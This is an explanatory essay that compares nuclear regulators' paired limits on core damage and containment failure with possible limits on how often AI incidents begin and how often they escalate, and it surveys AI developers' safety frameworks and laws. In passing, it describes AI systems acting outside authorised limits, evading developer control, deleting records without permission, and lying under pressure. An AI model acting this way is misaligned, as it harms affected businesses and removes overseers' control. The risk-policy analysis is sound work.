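# Separate limits on how often AI incidents begin and on how many become catastrophes

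## Why do reactor regulators set one limit on core damage and another on release?

Nuclear regulators in the United States and many other countries use one numerical target for how often a reactor's fuel may suffer severe damage and a second, stricter one for how often a large amount of radioactive material may escape. The targets are separate because severe fuel damage doesn't always lead to a large release. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, much of the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactive material escaped.

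Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) could make the same split, with one limit on how often harmful incidents begin and another on the share of them that become catastrophes. Whether that would be a good idea depends partly on why reactor regulators wanted two limits and how strictly they enforced them. Regulators in the United States did not enforce them very strictly.

### From initiating event to release

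A severe reactor accident starts with an initiating event. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) give a reactor trip (a sudden shutdown) and a loss of power from the grid as examples. Usually backup systems keep water moving over the fuel and the event goes no further. If enough of them fail, the fuel, which still gives off heat after shutdown, overheats and eventually melts. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which gave American regulators their first method for quantifying the risk of such accidents, found that a potentially large release of radioactive material could occur only if fuel melted. Edwards reprints that part of the study's summary in *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*.

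The reactor sits inside the containment, a strong, leak-tight building, so even if the core melts, a large release requires a further failure. Steam and gas may build up until the building breaks, or radioactive material may escape through a pipe that leads outside.

Engineers estimate the odds at each stage by probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways equipment and people can fail, then combine the probabilities. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) that severely damage the fuel. The conditional containment failure probability is the estimated chance that the containment fails after core damage. Large early release frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate.

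The common American benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 10 for containment failure. Multiplied together they give the frequency of a release:

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per reactor-year

A fleet of 100 reactors at exactly those values would expect one damaged core per century and one release per thousand years.

The one-in-ten figure is an average. In a letter from about 1989 on a new boiling-water reactor design, NRC staff discussed a goal that weighted the figure over all credible core damage sequences. A plant could therefore meet the goal even if containment was almost certain to fail in a few rare sequences.

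### Why a low core damage estimate was not enough

The case for a separate requirement on containment goes back to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent panel of experts that advises the NRC. After Three Mile Island, the Committee urged the NRC to adopt numerical safety goals, and in October 1980 it sent a trial set, which Hossein Nourbakhsh describes in the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The Committee proposed limits on the risk of death to individuals and to society, and also on a series of increasingly severe "hazard states" inside the reactor. The goal for large-scale fuel melt was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A separate limit covered the chance of a large release if the fuel had already melted.

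The Committee wanted that last limit because it thought it would be difficult to show with very high confidence that melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Suppose a designer calculates that the fuel will melt once in ten million reactor-years. If the calculation is right, the containment hardly matters, and a regulator who cares only about releases has little reason to insist on a good one. But the calculation is only as good as the list of failures it is based on. An earthquake can disable several backups at once, and a saboteur can do so deliberately. The Committee named both, along with other multiple failures. A limit on release *given* a melt addresses this problem because the containment must meet it however low the estimated melt frequency is.

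The Committee made the same point in a 1982 letter to the NRC, saying that a containment able to cope with a melted core would make up, at least in part, for uncertainty about how often cores melt. It would not make up for all of it, because an earthquake violent enough to melt the core may also crack the containment, which would then give much less protection than it does on average.

Industry was less keen on a second limit. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed the same 1 in 10,000 for serious core damage in 1981 but no figure for containment. It argued that a limit focused on prevention would avoid undue emphasis on mitigation. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, argued that utilities already have a strong financial incentive to prevent core melts, because a melt destroys a very expensive plant. He thought this incentive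 might often justify stricter prevention than public safety would. Containment and remote siting protect the public but not the plant, so Starr wanted the NRC to set the criteria for them. His argument doesn't depend on the Committee's concern about earthquakes, but it also leads to a separate requirement for mitigation.

Only a release harms the public, but the Commission argued in its 1986 policy statement on safety goals that a damaged core erodes public confidence and destabilises the industry even when nobody is hurt. The core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 does not come from any calculation of harm. In 1996 the ACRS noted that one could work backwards from the NRC's health objectives to a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000, at least ten times looser, but it wanted to keep 1 in 10,000 and make it a fundamental goal.

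The next year, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, set out the pros and cons in a memorandum attached to Callan (1998), *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*. The pros were that the NRC already used the number as if it were fundamental and that it expressed defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The cons were that several operating plants did not meet it by their own estimates and that it was hard to justify in terms of risk to society.

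### What the Commission allowed in 1990, and its cautions

The 1986 policy statement contains two numerical objectives, both about deaths. An average person living nearby should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The surrounding population's risk of fatal cancer from the reactor should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. The Commission dropped a core melt figure from its 1983 trial version. It also proposed, for further study, a guideline that a large release should happen less than once in 1,000,000 reactor-years.

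The health objectives give little guidance to an engineer designing a pump or a pressure vessel. In 1987 the ACRS proposed a hierarchy with the health objectives near the top and plant objectives below them. The plant objectives included a core melt frequency below 1 in 10,000 and "less than one chance in ten" of a large release across the whole family of core melt scenarios. The Committee also wanted a third, on how well the operators run the plant, but admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to write one.

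On 15 June 1990, the Commission's secretary wrote in *SECY-89-102* that the staff could "partition" the large release guideline into one objective for core damage and another for containment (Chilk, 1990). The Commission wanted to set minimum levels for both prevention and mitigation so that a design would not rely entirely on one of them. It called 1 in 10,000 a very useful benchmark for core damage. It did not object to one in ten for containment in "evolutionary" designs, which improve on existing plants, but it attached three cautions to that figure.

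First, the one-in-ten rule must not indirectly impose a stricter release limit. For a design with a core damage frequency of 1 in 1,000,000, the rule would lower the allowed release frequency to 1 in 10,000,000, ten times stricter than the guideline the Commission had put forward.

The Commission also told the staff to frame the figure so that it did not discourage extra prevention. It gave no example, but suppose a design would suffer 100 core damage accidents in a million reactor-years and the containment would fail in 10 of them, which just meets the one-in-ten mark. Engineers then eliminate 60 of the accidents, all of a kind that the containment would have handled. The containment still fails in 10 of the remaining 40. Core damage has fallen by more than half and releases have not risen, but the share of accidents in which the containment fails has gone from one in ten to one in four,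 so the design no longer passes. Any limit on a ratio can penalize prevention in this way, and a regulator who wants one has to decide beforehand how to treat such a case.

The last caution was that a deterministic test, which a design passes or fails without any probabilities, might serve the same purpose, and that the staff should accept a workable one as an alternative if someone proposed it. In 1993 the Commission approved such a test for a newer class of designs, to complement the one-in-ten figure. Under this test, the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents. An engineer can check that against stress limits for steel and concrete.

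None of this was binding. Chilk wrote that the partitioned objectives were "not to be imposed as requirements themselves", though they could serve as a basis for guidance. The Commission considered risk assessments still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Eleven days later, in a second memorandum (Chilk, in *SECY-90-16*), it rejected a staff proposal for a stricter core damage goal for advanced designs and kept the goal at 1 in 10,000. More than thirty years later, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) still described such metrics as informing the NRC's decisions without being a formal requirement. By then the NRC had proposed a rule, known as Part 53, that would require applicants to put forward a comprehensive risk metric and show that they met it.

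### The release that nobody could define

The NRC needed a definition of a large release before it could count them, and the 1986 statement had not given one. The staff first suggested any release that could cause an early death off the site. The Commission wanted a definition that depended on the plant and not on who lived around it, so the staff tried to find the amount of radioactivity that would cause at least one early death at a representative site.

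Defining a large release by its health effects did not work. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Definition of a Large Release for Use with the Safety Goal Policy* (1992) gives two reasons. The health effects turned out to depend in very complicated ways on the particular plant and accident. Also, a release just large enough to kill one person, at the frequency in the guideline, carried far less risk than the health objectives allowed. As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a release kills one of them once in a million reactor-years. Each resident's yearly risk is then one in a billion. The NRC usually translates its objective for prompt deaths as 5 in 10 million a year, which is 500 times higher.

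By 1993 the staff had concluded that any definition of a large release, combined with a frequency of 1 in 1,000,000, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and they asked to stop work on one. The ACRS agreed, because a definition would either replace the existing goals or, if it matched them, add nothing. The Committee considered limits of 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 10 for containment failure an adequate substitute, and easier to understand. These limits also helped ensure that a plant did not end up with "great core protection but marginal containment performance". The Commission ended the work that June.

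The term "large release" remained in use in the licensing of new designs, where the NRC still expected a large release frequency below 1 in 1,000,000. Reactor vendors had to define the term themselves. According to *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors* (2009), a white paper from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, some chose a threshold that they described as much less than large. Containment failure had no standard definition either. Vendors generally measured it by dividing the large release frequency by the core damage frequency. This ratio was below about one in ten for all the designs, but it depended on how each vendor defined a large release.

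### How operating plants came to have two frequencies

For plants already running, the Electric Power Research Institute introduced a different measure in 1995, large early release frequency, which was defined without counting deaths. It covered two kinds of accident. In the first, the containment fails before molten fuel breaches the reactor vessel, or within four hours afterward, and the hole is big enough to empty the building within an hour. In the second, core damage comes with a bypass of the containment. An analyst can look for both in a model of the plant, because both are defined by what happens to the plant itself.

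In 1997, NRC staff took up the idea but defined the release more loosely, as a significant one that occurs before the people close by have effectively evacuated. They set the guideline at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, compared with 1 in 10,000 for core damage. The NRC (1997) treated the new figure as a measure of mitigation and as a surrogate for its objective on early deaths. At first, the figure had a modest use in reviewing licence changes. If a plant was above either guideline, a utility requesting a change would have to show that it lowered the risk or left it the same.

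The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that a guideline of 1 in 100,000 roughly agrees with the old one of 1 in 1,000,000, despite being ten times higher. Its reason was that in many large early releases, the wind or the progress of the evacuation would prevent any early deaths. It also pointed out that the factor of ten between the two newer guidelines is consistent with a containment that fails at most one time in ten.

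The two frequency limits don't ensure that containment will hold if the core is damaged. A plant whose core damage frequency is just under 1 in 100,000 per year would meet both limits even if its containment failed early in every core damage accident. The ACRS worried about this kind of plant in 1993, and only a limit on the share of core damage accidents in which containment fails would rule it out. NRC staff may still notice such a plant, because they must also weigh defence in depth, and in cost-benefit reviews they look harder at any plant where the chance of early containment failure exceeds one in ten. But in 2012 the Commission decided that new plants would move to large early release frequency by the time they first load fuel, and that it would stop using the conditional containment failure probability, which measures that share, after that point. The limit on the share is therefore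 now used mainly to assess designs before plants operate.

Other countries mostly pair two frequencies as well. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty national organisations. Hungary sets limits of 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large or early release at existing plants, and makes both ten times stricter for new ones. Switzerland sets its core damage limit in law. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical limits. Finland comes closest to limiting the share. In its new plants, accidents in which the containment fails early may make up only a small part of the core damage frequency, though the criterion gives no figure for "small".

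### The same two quantities for AI

For AI, the counterpart of core damage is an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes or begins to cause serious harm, or acts outside its authorised limits. A catastrophe is an incident whose harm exceeds a stated threshold, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Incident frequency, the number of incidents that begin per year or per unit of AI use, corresponds to core damage frequency. The escalation share, the fraction of incidents that become catastrophes, corresponds to the conditional containment failure probability. Multiplying incident frequency by the escalation share gives the catastrophe frequency, just as multiplying the two corresponding reactor figures gives the release frequency. Prevention stops incidents from beginning, and mitigation keeps those that do begin from growing.

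Reactor regulators set their first limit on core damage. They could have set it on initiating events, and NRC staff do calculate the chance that a given initiating event leads to core damage. Core damage is a later stage that is serious in itself, but a barrier still stands between it and the public.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI agents manage files for thousands of businesses, and that 200 times a year one of them starts deleting records without permission. Someone nearly always notices and restores the files, but in 1 case out of 2,000 the deletions spread through connected payment systems and cost more than $1 billion. The incident frequency is 200 a year, the escalation share is 1 in 2,000, and the catastrophe frequency is therefore 0.1 a year, or one per decade. Narrower permissions for the agents would reduce the incident frequency, while better backups and a quick way to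 cut off an agent's access would reduce the escalation share.

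## What do AI developers' frameworks and AI laws limit today?

AI developers mostly limit what a model may be able to do before they add stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, but none of the current versions gives a number for how often incidents may begin, what share of them may become catastrophes, or how often catastrophes may happen. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York don't give one either.

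The usual tool is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. A capability threshold resembles a rule that reactors above a certain power need stronger containment. That rule may well be sensible, because a bigger reactor holds more radioactive material, but nobody can work out from a reactor's power how often its core will melt.

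### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets three tiers of capability for most kinds of risk. For cyberattacks, a model in the second tier can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model in the third can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

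OpenAI does estimate probabilities for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. But it doesn't publish the level it considers acceptable, so an outsider can't tell whether a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would pass. OpenAI also sometimes treats a model as over a threshold when tests can't rule that out. This safety margin allows for error in measuring what the model can do, but that error is only part of the uncertainty about how much harm will follow.

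Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, lists capability thresholds and, for each one, the argument a developer should be able to make. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, the developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it.

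Read literally, this limits how much a model may add to the catastrophe frequency, but the policy puts no number on "significantly". If a model raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, reviewers could disagree about whether the increase was significant, because the risk would have doubled but risen by only 1 in 10,000. The numbers that the policy does contain describe abilities. For example, one test of whether AI has automated research is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

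The strong arguments are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. Its previous policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now publishes a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify that risk. These reports may show how large Anthropic thinks the risk is, but there is no stated limit to compare it with.

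Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to having limits at two levels of harm. Its "critical capability levels" mark abilities that could lead to severe harm. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" for less advanced abilities that could lead to significant harm. One covers models that might help people carry out chemical or biological attacks with significant but not severe consequences. Before releasing a model that has reached either kind of level, Google DeepMind must judge that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

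This resembles the two frequencies that reactor regulators use, with the word "acceptable" in place of both numbers. But it doesn't limit escalation, because a small chemical attack is usually a separate event from a large one and not an early stage of it, whereas every large release from a reactor starts with a damaged core.

Google DeepMind may also consider how often related incidents have happened and how bad they were, but no particular frequency rules out a release. If people often try to misuse models of a certain kind, the safeguards have to be stronger. The company may also consider what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is just as capable and has weak safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk.

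Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, works backwards from the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent. A model is high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that ends in one of them, and Meta must then reduce the risk to that of a model that could not contribute substantially. The framework includes only catastrophes whose effects are immediate or that nobody could feasibly remedy. It leaves gradual or partly reversible harms to Meta's other safety processes. A good response after an incident begins would probably help most with those harms.

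For loss of control, though, Meta starts from failures of the controls themselves rather than from the final harm. Examples are losing the ability to test models properly before deployment or to monitor them in operation. Meta focuses on these failures because many different routes to disaster pass through them. They are quite similar to core damage in a reactor, but reactor engineers estimate how often the containment will hold after core damage, while Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow a control failure. This in effect sets the escalation share at 100 percent. If that were right, a limit on control failures would already be a limit on catastrophes, and a second limit would add nothing.

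### xAI's test rates

Of the five developers, xAI came nearest to a numerical limit. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 December 2025) set two conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

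Neither rate measures how often incidents happen. The 1 in 20 refers to a fixed set of questions, but the number of dangerous answers in real use also depends on how many dangerous questions people ask. If the test rate carries over, the same model gives 50 dangerous answers a year when people ask 1,000 dangerous questions and 5,000 when they ask 100,000.

The test rate may not carry over anyway. Someone who wants an answer can rephrase the question, and if each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time:

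1 − (19/20)^20 ≈ 0.64

But most people who get a dangerous answer will probably do nothing with it. To turn the test rate into an incident frequency, xAI would have had to estimate how many people ask, how hard they try and how many act on the answer.

The MASK limit was even further from an estimate of harm. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected to the same limit in an earlier version of the framework, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. It also isn't clear that the limit was firm. When xAI released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the MASK results were not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of the post pointed out that the framework made no exception for how people would use a model.

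xAI has since dropped both numbers. Under its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, the company estimates the probability and severity of each risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some of the wording matches OpenAI's. The framework refers to risk tiers but does not list them. It is arguably better in one respect, because xAI now undertakes to estimate harm and not just to measure answers to test questions, but an outsider could at least check the old limits against a test result.

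### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a severity threshold for catastrophic risk. As xAI quotes the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only listed kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

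A developer learns from this which harms to plan for, but not how rare to make them. American nuclear regulators had the opposite problem, because they had a frequency for a "large release" but no agreed definition of one. A limit on catastrophes needs both a definition and a frequency.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with thresholds they choose themselves, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The reports could eventually help someone count incidents, but the law doesn't limit how many a developer may have.

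New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but it didn't define "unreasonable" with a number. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

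The European Union comes closer to regulating acceptable risk. Its AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025 and enforcement starts in August 2026.

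Developers who sign the code commit to setting their own criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. A reporting duty doesn't make release depend on risk in this way. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, developers must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on capabilities. A developer may add risk estimates to its tiers, as OpenAI does for cyberattacks, but it doesn't have to set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

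The table leaves out New York, which is close to California.

| Framework or law | What leads to stricter safeguards | Which harms count | Limit on the risk of those harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability tiers | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | "Acceptable levels"; no number |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | "Strong argument" that catastrophe is not significantly more likely; no number |
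| Google DeepMind | Two kinds of capability level | Significant harm and severe harm | "Acceptable level" for each; no number |
| Meta | Ability to contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Listed catastrophes and control failures | Risk no higher than that of a "moderate or lower" model; no number |
| xAI, 2025 | Harmful requests and test results | Includes California's definition | Two test rates; no number for harm |
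| xAI, 2026 | Risk tiers, not listed | Severe or systemic harm in four areas | "Acceptable"; no number |
| EU code | Capability tiers that developers define | Systemic risks | Criteria that developers write |
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds that developers define | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | None |

Several entries in the last column are limits on catastrophe frequency, expressed in words rather than numbers. None of the frameworks or laws limits the escalation share, even in words.

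### The proposal for explicit risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that developers and regulators add the missing number by setting risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For example, a threshold might cap how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

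A developer could use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk of each new model and withholding it if the estimate is too high. It could also use the threshold indirectly, to decide where to set its capability thresholds and how strong its safeguards should be. Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend the indirect use. The developer chooses an acceptable level of risk and works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. It then looks for the level of ability at which the risk would become too high.

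Here is an invented example. Suppose a developer decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. It estimates that 50 groups a year would try one, and that a model with a certain level of skill would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. The added risk is about:

50 × 1/100,000 = 1/2,000 per year

That is five times too high. The developer should therefore set a capability threshold at or below this level of skill, and require safeguards there that stop at least 80 percent of the groups from getting the model's help. When testing a model later, the developer only has to measure the model's skill and its safeguards. It doesn't have to estimate the number of terrorist groups again unless the world changes.

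Koessler and colleagues make several arguments for doing this. The most important is that people outside the company care about harm, and a capability is only a proxy for harm. A developer that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may also unintentionally be much stricter about biology than about, say, hacking. Once it has built a model, it has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and a risk threshold set in advance makes that harder. Such a threshold also leaves the developer free to find cheaper or better safeguards, because it specifies the result rather than the method.

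The main argument against this is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, researchers don't understand very well why models fail, and the relevant information is divided between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists. In the example above, both the figure of 50 groups and the effect on each group's chances could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A developer under pressure to release a model could pick the lower figures and still look rigorous. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an estimate into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and giving each stage to a different assessor, so that no one assessor could easily steer the result.

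Choosing the acceptable level of risk is hard too. Across the cited industries and countries, the tolerated frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. AI could also bring large benefits, which might justify accepting more risk, but there is no agreed way to weigh a new medicine against a cyberattack. A regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each developer or to all of them together.

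For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. For instance, a developer that exceeded a threshold might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator. The NRC treated its core damage and containment figures in much the same way in 1990, for a similar reason.

### Why capability still stands in for risk

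Within a month, and sometimes in an afternoon, a developer can test whether a model solves a set of hacking problems. To estimate the risk, it also has to know who will try to use the model for an attack, how skilled they are, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. OpenAI and xAI now say they estimate likelihood, but Google DeepMind warns that the science is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic found that even listing the safeguards for future models in advance was too rigid.

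The comparison with planes and reactors may also be limited. An airliner does roughly the same thing on every flight, so a failure rate per flight-hour is a useful measure. In its 2025 framework, xAI argued that AI differs from aerospace engineering because people can use a model in too many ways to anticipate. An hour of helping with homework doesn't carry the same risk as an hour of running a company's servers, so a failure rate per hour of use would be less useful. Reactors also mainly endanger people living nearby, whereas a model may cause harm in any country where someone uses it.

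*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the comparison and rates developers on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Both positions can be right, because a company can adopt the practice of writing down its acceptable risk before it builds something, even if it lacks failure statistics like those industries have.

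Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk threshold can apply to a potentially harmful event, such as a successful cyberattack or a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon, as well as to the deaths or damage that follow. The likelihood of the event is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of the harm, but it is harder to decide how often to allow the event, because that depends on how often it leads to serious harm. They set aside thresholds for events for simplicity, and they don't propose a separate limit on how often such events lead to harm.

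## What would a second limit add to a single limit on catastrophes?

A numerical limit on catastrophe frequency would already go further than any of the AI frameworks and laws described above. The main reason for a regulator to also ask about the escalation share, even if a developer met that limit, is that the developer may be badly wrong about how often incidents begin.

Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) stand for incident frequency, q for the escalation share and F for catastrophe frequency. Then:

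F = λq

In an invented example, a developer sells an AI system that helps control electricity grids, and utilities install many copies. An incident counts as a catastrophe if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The regulator limits F to 1 in 10,000 per year for each copy. Reactor engineers and regulators made several of the arguments below about reactors. Only arithmetic supports extending them to AI, because no AI regulator has tried such limits.

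### The case for limiting only catastrophes

If the public mainly cares about catastrophes, a limit on F, the expected number of catastrophes per year, already covers that concern. Suppose one grid system has an incident every 10 years, and 1 in 1,000 of its incidents becomes a catastrophe. A rival system has an incident every 1,000 years, and 1 in 10 becomes a catastrophe. Both have an F of 1 in 10,000, so both meet the target.

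Now suppose the regulator replaces the target with a limit of 1 in 100 on each of λ and q. Any system that meets both limits also meets the old target, because 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. But the first system now fails because of its λ and the rival fails because of its q, although neither has become more dangerous. The rival's failure is especially odd because it causes no more catastrophes than the first system and has a hundredth as many incidents.

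Paired limits can also waste money. Halving either λ or q halves F, so a developer under a single limit can choose whichever is cheaper. If better testing would halve λ for $1 million and an emergency shutdown system would halve q for $10 million, a limit on q may still force the developer to buy the shutdown system. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, Griesmeyer and Okrent's 1980 review of proposed limits for reactors, suggests that regulators could encourage new ways of controlling risk by specifying only the goal. It adds that this might cause long delays if nobody found a good method or if people disputed the methods developers proposed.

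Secondary limits may also turn out much stricter than the goal they serve. NRC staff meant their guideline of 1 in 100,000 for large early releases to meet the agency's objective on early deaths without undue conservatism. The Electric Power Research Institute, or EPRI, later pointed to analyses that put the consequences of a release much lower. At one plant, even the most serious releases that analysts expected carried a risk of early death of only 1.5 in a million. For a plant exactly at the guideline, the yearly risk would be:

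1/100,000 × 1.5/1,000,000 = 1.5 in 100 billion

The NRC's objective, about 5 in 10 million, is more than 30,000 times higher. A regulator might want that much margin, but it should at least ask for it knowingly.

### If incidents begin more often than the developer thinks

Suppose the grid developer claims a λ of 1 in 10,000 and has no mitigation, so every incident becomes a catastrophe (q = 1). If that claim is right, F is exactly 1 in 10,000 and the system passes.

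The developer's evidence is that 100 copies have run for three years without an incident, which makes 300 system-years. If the true λ were 1 in 100, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of a record that clean:

e^(−300/100) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

The record therefore gives fairly good evidence that λ is below 1 in 100, but it can't show that λ is as low as 1 in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 system-years without an incident.

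If the true λ is 1 in 100, F is also 1 in 100, which is 100 times the target. If the regulator had also limited q to 1 in 100, F would be 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, which meets the target. But if the developer was right about λ all along, the second limit would lower F to 1 in 1,000,000, and the developer would have had to make the system 100 times safer than the regulator wanted.

This is close to the argument that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) made in 1980 for limiting releases after a melt. But someone who wants only a limit on F has a good answer to it. The regulator's mistake was to accept the developer's best guess. If there is a 90 percent chance that the developer is right and a 10 percent chance that λ is really 1 in 100, the average is:

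0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/900

That is about 11 times the target, so a regulator who accounted for the uncertainty would reject the system even without a limit on q. The ACRS set its 1980 limits on averages of this kind, partly to allow for uncertainty, according to the NRC's history of its safety goals, but it still wanted the separate limit on releases.

A regulator could also require more confidence that a facility meets the limit. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe a 1975 British proposal by Bowen for facilities that could cause a disaster. Bowen wanted the operator to show with high confidence, perhaps 99 percent, that such a facility met the ordinary frequency limit. He preferred this to a lower limit because it would be hard to show that a facility met a lower one. He also argued that after a disaster it is hard to tell whether people were unlucky or had accepted an analysis that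 greatly underestimated the risk. Okrent and Whipple made a similar proposal in 1977, with a confidence level of about 90 percent, and noted that it would reward operators for collecting better data.

Under a rule like this, the grid developer could either collect far more evidence about λ or add mitigation. A developer who had shown that incidents were extremely rare would not need mitigation. Such a rule seems fairer than a fixed limit on q, and it deals well with a record that is simply too short.

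A single limit deals less well with causes that nobody has thought of. Suppose the causes the developer can think of add up to a λ of 1 in 10,000 per year, but it has missed a new kind of cyberattack that will cause incidents at a rate of 1 in 100 per year. The true λ is then 0.0101. If the regulator makes the target for F 100 times stricter, the developer may reduce the known causes to 1 in 1,000,000. The true λ is now 0.010001, so the public is hardly any safer. A confidence level calculated from the same list also leaves out the cyberattack, and 300 system-years without an incident are weak evidence if the attackers haven't started yet.

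Mitigation can work against causes that nobody listed. If operators can disconnect the AI system and run the grid by hand, they may not need to know why it misbehaved. With q at 1 in 100, the missed cyberattack causes a catastrophe about once every 10,000 years per copy. This assumes that the attack doesn't also disable the disconnect switch, a big assumption that needs separate treatment.

The argument for a second limit therefore depends on what kind of mistake developers make. If their estimates of λ are all too low by a factor of 100, a target 100 times stricter would correct for it, but a stricter target does very little if they leave out whole causes. Developers of new AI systems seem likely to leave out causes, because people keep finding new ways to use and attack these systems.

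Mitigation also lets people discover the mistake with less harm. Suppose utilities run 1,000 copies of the grid system, and λ is really 1 in 100. About ten incidents would begin in the first year, rather than the 0.1 implied by the developer's claim. All ten would be catastrophes without mitigation, but if q is 1 in 100, there is about a 90 percent chance that none would be, and people would still learn from the incidents that the developer was wrong about λ.

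### If the mitigation fails

The developer can also be wrong about q, so a limit on q is useful only if somebody can check it. Suppose the developer claims that operators will stop 99 out of 100 incidents, but in practice they stop none. If λ is 1 in 100, F is then also 1 in 100.

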